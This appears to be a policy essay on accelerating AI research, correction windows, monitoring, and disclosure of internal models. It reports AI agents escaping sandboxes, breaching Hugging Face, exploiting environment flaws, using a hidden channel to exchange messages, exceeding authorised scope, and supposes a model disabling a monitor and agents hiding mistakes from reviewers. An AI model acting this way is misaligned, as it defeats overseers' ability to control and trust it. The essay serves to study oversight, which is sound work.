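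The July fix also closed only the security holes OpenAI had found, and the agents were still willing to exploit others to complete their tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. While the first message board was in use, OpenAI was also training the agents that later rebuilt it. The behaviour may therefore have become part of the model before anyone removed the conditions that encouraged it.

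Working out what had happened took longer. After six days of work at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, more than five weeks after the containment. In September, another model reached the internet from an isolated training run. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, without live internet access, 18 weeks after staff first saw agents escape. It had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

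OpenAI could have corrected the problem in much less than those 18 weeks if it had acted on the early warnings. But these errors left obvious traces and harmed another company, which made them easier to take seriously than most. If each generation normally takes 24 weeks, OpenAI could have finished three in 18 weeks at five times the pace.

### A 30-minute alert

OpenAI has since made detection much faster. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, from probes that examine a model's internal activity to AI agents that investigate suspicious cases. OpenAI replayed the escaped agents' recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. Business Today reports that in this replay the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

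Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. The real escape in September is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. In July, OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors on the evaluations, so part of the improvement came from switching them on.

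OpenAI believes the earlier warning would have given its staff time to intervene. That is plausible, but staff also had time to intervene after the June alert, and they let the evaluation continue. A faster alert leads to faster correction only if its recipients understand it.

The result is also weak evidence of how quickly a company would find a hidden flaw. An escape happens at a particular moment and leaves a network connection that should not exist. If a model misreports a few failed experiments, there may be no such moment, and each report may look normal by itself. Somebody has to compare the reports with the original data to see a pattern, then rule out honest mistakes. Monitors that catch escapes within minutes could miss such a flaw for months. OpenAI is still testing whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI. To compensate, it sends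 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag to the next layer of review.

### AI that does alignment research

The main reply to premise 4 is that AI will speed up alignment research as well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has many more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If so, automated researchers could help alignment a great deal, perhaps more than they help capability research, where a shortage of chips may limit the benefit of extra labour.

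*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), part of an Anthropic research programme, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model to reduce it. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Monitors rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

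The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. Anthropic measures success by the "safety gap", the distance between the original model's score and a perfect one, and the methods closed between 26% and 96% of it. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

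On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human methods closed 20%, but these figures exaggerate the difference. The agents' figure comes from the best of about 150 attempts in a run, while the human figure is the average for six researchers, who could not see their results and try again. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception performed only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues say the study isn't a direct comparison and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a company could afford to try many more ideas with agents.

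The fixes may have had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company would have to check whether those drops were real before using the methods, which would take more time.

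In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to what a company would need during rapid progress, when it might have to use one generation to align the next. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap by creating about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, reached 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Anthropic scored Sonnet 5's solution with the same auditing tool that Sonnet 5 had used to improve it.

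Chen and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that AI can reduce the time to develop a fix from weeks to days. But people had noticed these ten problems, defined them and built or chosen the benchmarks before the agents started, so the experiment shows little about how much AI could shorten those earlier steps.

### Failures that nobody has a test for

Agents can make hundreds of attempts at a problem only if they can find out which attempts worked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often creates a fixed test after identifying a type of failure, and that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. Agents have no score to improve for an unforeseen failure until somebody notices it.

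The Hugging Face agents show why success on familiar problems may not carry over. Pachocki notes that they kept to a limit on manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. They could have scored well on a test that covered only manipulating people.

Chen and colleagues point out that some problems may appear only when agents work for days, so testing for them would also take longer. Five agents working in parallel can complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If each attempt also needed a three-day trial to check whether the problem was gone, the search would take about 90 days. More capable agents might need fewer attempts, but they could not shorten the trial without changing what it tests. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, which is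 easier to measure.

AI agents might also produce alignment research that looks better than it is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training will leave agents making mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 90. If the company trains away everything the reviewers catch, the agent makes only ten mistakes, but the reviewers miss all of them. The agent is more accurate, but a review that finds no mistakes is now weak evidence that the work is correct. If a company combined many such results, it could become far too confident that a model was safe.

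*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to improve how people evaluate AI work. Better tests for deception, for example, could help people decide whether to trust an agent's more theoretical research. This approach is probably the best hope for speeding up all four steps, since AI could then also help notice and diagnose failures. It would have to happen before progress becomes too fast, and the first improved tests would still depend on human judgement.

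Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that alignment methods have often come from general advances in AI. For instance, reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. But he also says today's training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to measure, and that alignment may not keep up with intelligence.

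### Slowing down

A company can also gain time to correct errors by delaying the next generation. In the example with five-week generations and a ten-week correction, delaying the first successor by just over five weeks would let the company finish the correction first, provided it kept working on it during the delay.

OpenAI has shown that a leading company will sometimes slow down voluntarily. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the escape in September. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes tests of the new safeguards, in which agents escaped from their virtual machines and found a hidden way to exchange messages. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and added checks for such communication. OpenAI's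 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow down releases.

OpenAI's 11-day pause would add less than 7% to a 24-week generation. The company paused in response to an incident it had already detected, and a hidden flaw would give it no reason to pause. A regular delay would apply even if no one had detected a flaw. Anthropic's temporary six-week delay, for example, would lengthen a five-week generation to about 11 weeks, just long enough for the ten-week correction.

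Voluntary commitments are also easy to change. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

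The new policy reflects the usual objection that a company that pauses alone will lose its place to a less careful one. This objection becomes stronger as progress speeds up. Suppose a company is 20 weeks of progress ahead of its nearest rival. At today's pace, it can pause for 20 weeks before the rival catches up. If the rival also speeds up fivefold, it catches up in four weeks, less than the five-week delay in the example.

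AI companies would reduce this problem by coordinating the pace of progress, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An extra year or two would leave time for five to ten consecutive ten-week corrections. The extra time would help less with flaws that appear only in more capable models, since people can't correct those until the models exist.

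Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on safety standards. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems. Companies that paused training could still use their existing models for defence, but those models might not be enough if a rival kept improving its own.

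Companies are more likely to accept a slowdown if they can verify that their competitors are slowing down too. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for verifying this and ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. They also want governments to consider limiting capability growth, which would directly restrict how far AI could advance while errors were being corrected. But they warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow down every company except one it favoured.

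## Gradual inside a company, sudden to outsiders

Staff at an AI company can watch automation advance a little every week, as agents take on another kind of task or need slightly less help. Outsiders see only what the company releases or reports, so they can learn of months of change in a single day. In a small example from OpenAI, the company's figures show that its median researcher's daily use of agent computing rose from just over $600 in mid-August 2026 to about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Staff could watch the increase as it happened, but outsiders knew only the August figure until 18 November, when they learned that usage had roughly quadrupled.

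Governments and outside researchers can't respond to an acceleration they haven't heard about. Until they learn of it, only the company's own staff can use the time available to correct problems.

### How far ahead internal models are

The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the release delay, which is the time between when staff first use a model and when the company releases it to customers. The table shows this gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first row uses the recent pace of 14 points a year, and the last row uses five times that pace.

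| Pace of progress | One-month delay | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 28 points a year | 2.3 | 7 | 14 |
| 70 points a year | 5.8 | 17.5 | 35 |

With a three-month delay, the gap is 3.5 points at the recent pace and 17.5 points at five times that pace. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, so the larger gap is about as large as the difference between these two models, which OpenAI released 13 months apart.

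If a company released every model exactly three months after staff began using it, outsiders would see the same curve, no steeper, three months late. They would therefore also learn of any change in the pace three months late. If progress became five times as fast on 1 January, the best public score would keep rising at the old pace until 1 April, while the internal models gained 17.5 points. By 1 July, outsiders would have seen three months of fast progress, and the internal models would have gained 35 points in total, which would have taken two and a half years at the old pace.

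Progress looks abrupt from outside when releases are rare or irregular. If a company improves its internal model every month at the recent pace, staff see steps of about 1.2 points. Customers who get a new model every six months see steps of 7 points, or 14 if the company skips a release. At five times the recent pace, even the monthly steps inside the company would be almost 6 points, so staff would see the change happen gradually but very fast.

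Outsiders may also overlook fast progress that happens in public. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares them to a bystander who can barely tell a car passing at 200 miles an hour from one passing at 300. The essay predicts that commentators might dismiss automated research as a disappointment even though progress had sped up dramatically, and that they would notice only when AI did something of a new kind.

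### Why models stay inside

Companies withhold some models because users could do harm with them. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. METR measured its time horizon, so the public could read about its abilities without being able to try it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but designed it to refuse advanced hacking tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. It planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer of these refusals only to a small, separately approved group, according to system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. A general index like the ECI doesn't measure this difference in access, because most customers have the same underlying model as the approved group but can't use all its abilities.

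Safety problems can also delay a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So customers went straight from GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newer model scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers saw this improvement all at once, while the staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had probably seen part of it earlier.

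Some safety checks reduce the gap because they delay internal use too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company introduced alignment tests that can block staff from using Astra and similar models.

A shortage of chips gives companies another reason to keep models in-house. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which Altman told staff about a new model codenamed Spud. OpenAI planned to shut down its video app Sora to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities. A company willing to close a public product to develop a model might also limit customers' access to that model, if the model speeds up its own researchers' work enough. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to limit access this way.

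Finally, companies keep quiet about methods their rivals could copy, and Anthropic gave this reason for redacting evidence from METR's assessment. This secrecy can hide the cause of an acceleration even after the resulting models are public.

### Why models come out

Companies also have strong reasons to release models quickly. They need revenue to pay for chips, and customers can switch to a rival with a better model. According to Engadget, GPT-6 Astra came out a little under two months after OpenAI's previous major models.

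As progress speeds up, competition does less to close the gap between a company's best model and the one it releases. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, which releases its best model immediately. At the recent pace, the leader is 3.5 points ahead, so it would fall behind if it released a model 5 points below its best. If both companies progress five times as fast, the same three-month lead is 17.5 points, and the leader can release a model 15 points below its best and still have the best product on the market.

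Leaks give outsiders some warning. The Information reported Altman's memo a few weeks before the release, so people outside OpenAI learned that he expected a "very strong model", but they didn't learn what it could do.

Companies sometimes reveal more by choice. In August 2026, almost four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model might reach its Critical level for hacking ability. IT Brief New Zealand called this a rare view into how a leading developer applies its safety process. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that in September, OpenAI claimed an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outsiders could infer that OpenAI had a model with extraordinary mathematical ability, but they could learn little from the announcement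 about how well it could do AI research.

### The first High model that customers could use

OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" at the High level for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

In August, OpenAI said that neither model in an update to GPT-5.6 reached High. GPT-6 Astra can't have been rated High either, because OpenAI released it in September and GPT-6.2 Astra would then not have been the first. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra but never released it, so it is an obvious candidate for an earlier High model, though the public wording neither confirms this nor rules it out.

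In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It promises to reduce the risks during development only if a model reaches Critical. OpenAI usually publishes its ratings when it releases a model, so a model rated High could help its researchers for months before outsiders learned of the rating.

### Research on internal deployment

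In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued that the most advanced systems would be deployed first inside the companies that built them, where their use was almost ungoverned. The two main dangers it described were that a misaligned system doing AI research might gain influence over its successors, and that a company might accumulate enormous power without outsiders noticing. Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, control which people and AI systems can access a new model, and share information with governments.

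Apollo's argument was mostly conceptual, because companies had published few figures on how they used their own models. By October 2026 there was more data, but Sarma and colleagues at RAND still found no systematic reporting, "from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors", on three questions:

- **How much of the research do AI systems do?** Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on this, but they measure different things.
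- **How much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs?** OpenAI's figure of $2,400 a day covers the cost of running agents, which may be much less than the cost of the experiments they launch.
- **How much do models improve because of ideas from AI?** OpenAI's November report, published after RAND's paper, contains only researchers' recollections on this point.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that internal research agents have the same access as trusted employees to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the development of future systems. Outsiders might see no sign of the problem until the company released an affected model.

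Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on automation, the pace of progress, and how companies decide to expand internal use. They also suggest testing new models independently before companies use them internally, and placing outside supervisors at some companies. They cite the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants.

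### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

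These summaries go to the state government, not the public, and the law doesn't require them to include any specific measures of automation. A company that began making progress five times as fast would have to report this only if it affected the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. At that pace, its internal models could gain 17.5 ECI points between two quarterly summaries. The law requires companies to report critical safety incidents sooner, normally within 15 days, but an acceleration of research doesn't count as an incident.

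New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates general-purpose models companies place on the EU market. Under one of its recitals, which guide how courts interpret the law, the Act's duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes, those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and they don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that only helps build the next commercial model would meet these conditions. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. This could cover internal use of a model the company intends to sell, but the code gives outsiders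 less assurance about a model the company never plans to release.

According to Chan and colleagues, current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. California's law has the second problem, and the EU's rules may have both.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Each organisation's access depends on its assignment. The table is based on the terms given in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

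| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that are only internal |
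| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo has the clearest rules on publication. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

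Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a model tried to disable a monitor. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the relevant logs, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. This protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it could also hide a real incident.

The agreements give assessors much less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen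 the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. It also quotes METR's view that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. More access alone might not be enough. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

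Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments as a first step but notes that none covers whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. As described, they also leave out the gap between internal and public models and the share of research that AI does. They could reveal a dangerous flaw in an internal model, which would help with the correction window, but outsiders are much less likely to learn from them that research has accelerated. METR's assessment at Anthropic did address that question, though with heavy redactions.

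### Do published figures remove the surprise?

AI companies already publish a lot about automation, which is the main objection to the idea that an acceleration would surprise outsiders. OpenAI issued two detailed reports within three months and wants the law to require such reports from every leading company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are "driving research progress" inside companies. METR's assessment at Anthropic included scores for unreleased models. By November 2026, anyone who had read these documents knew that agents were doing far more research than in the spring and that Anthropic's progress had probably accelerated.

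However, the size of the acceleration surprised both METR's team and Greenblatt, who are among the best-informed people outside the companies. They should have predicted it if public figures were enough to reveal it, so their surprise is strong evidence that important information was still available only inside. It also shows that eleven weeks of access can correct outsiders' beliefs, even if they can't publish everything they see.

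Companies also choose what to disclose in voluntary reports. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". If the allegation is correct, the best-known incidents give a poor idea of how often such failures happen. A company far ahead of its rivals might have even less reason to publish figures that would draw attention from competitors and governments.

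Published figures reduce the surprise for people who follow them closely, but they become less useful as progress speeds up. On 17 November, the newest public figures on OpenAI's agents covered their work in August. That delay is tolerable if capability rises by 3.5 ECI points in three months, but not if it rises by 17.5.

Regulators could deal with this by tying reports to progress instead of the calendar. If a company had to report whenever its best internal model gained 5 ECI points, it would report about every four months at the recent pace and every 26 days at five times that pace. An outside auditor would have to check when the company tested its models, because it could otherwise delay a report by delaying the test.
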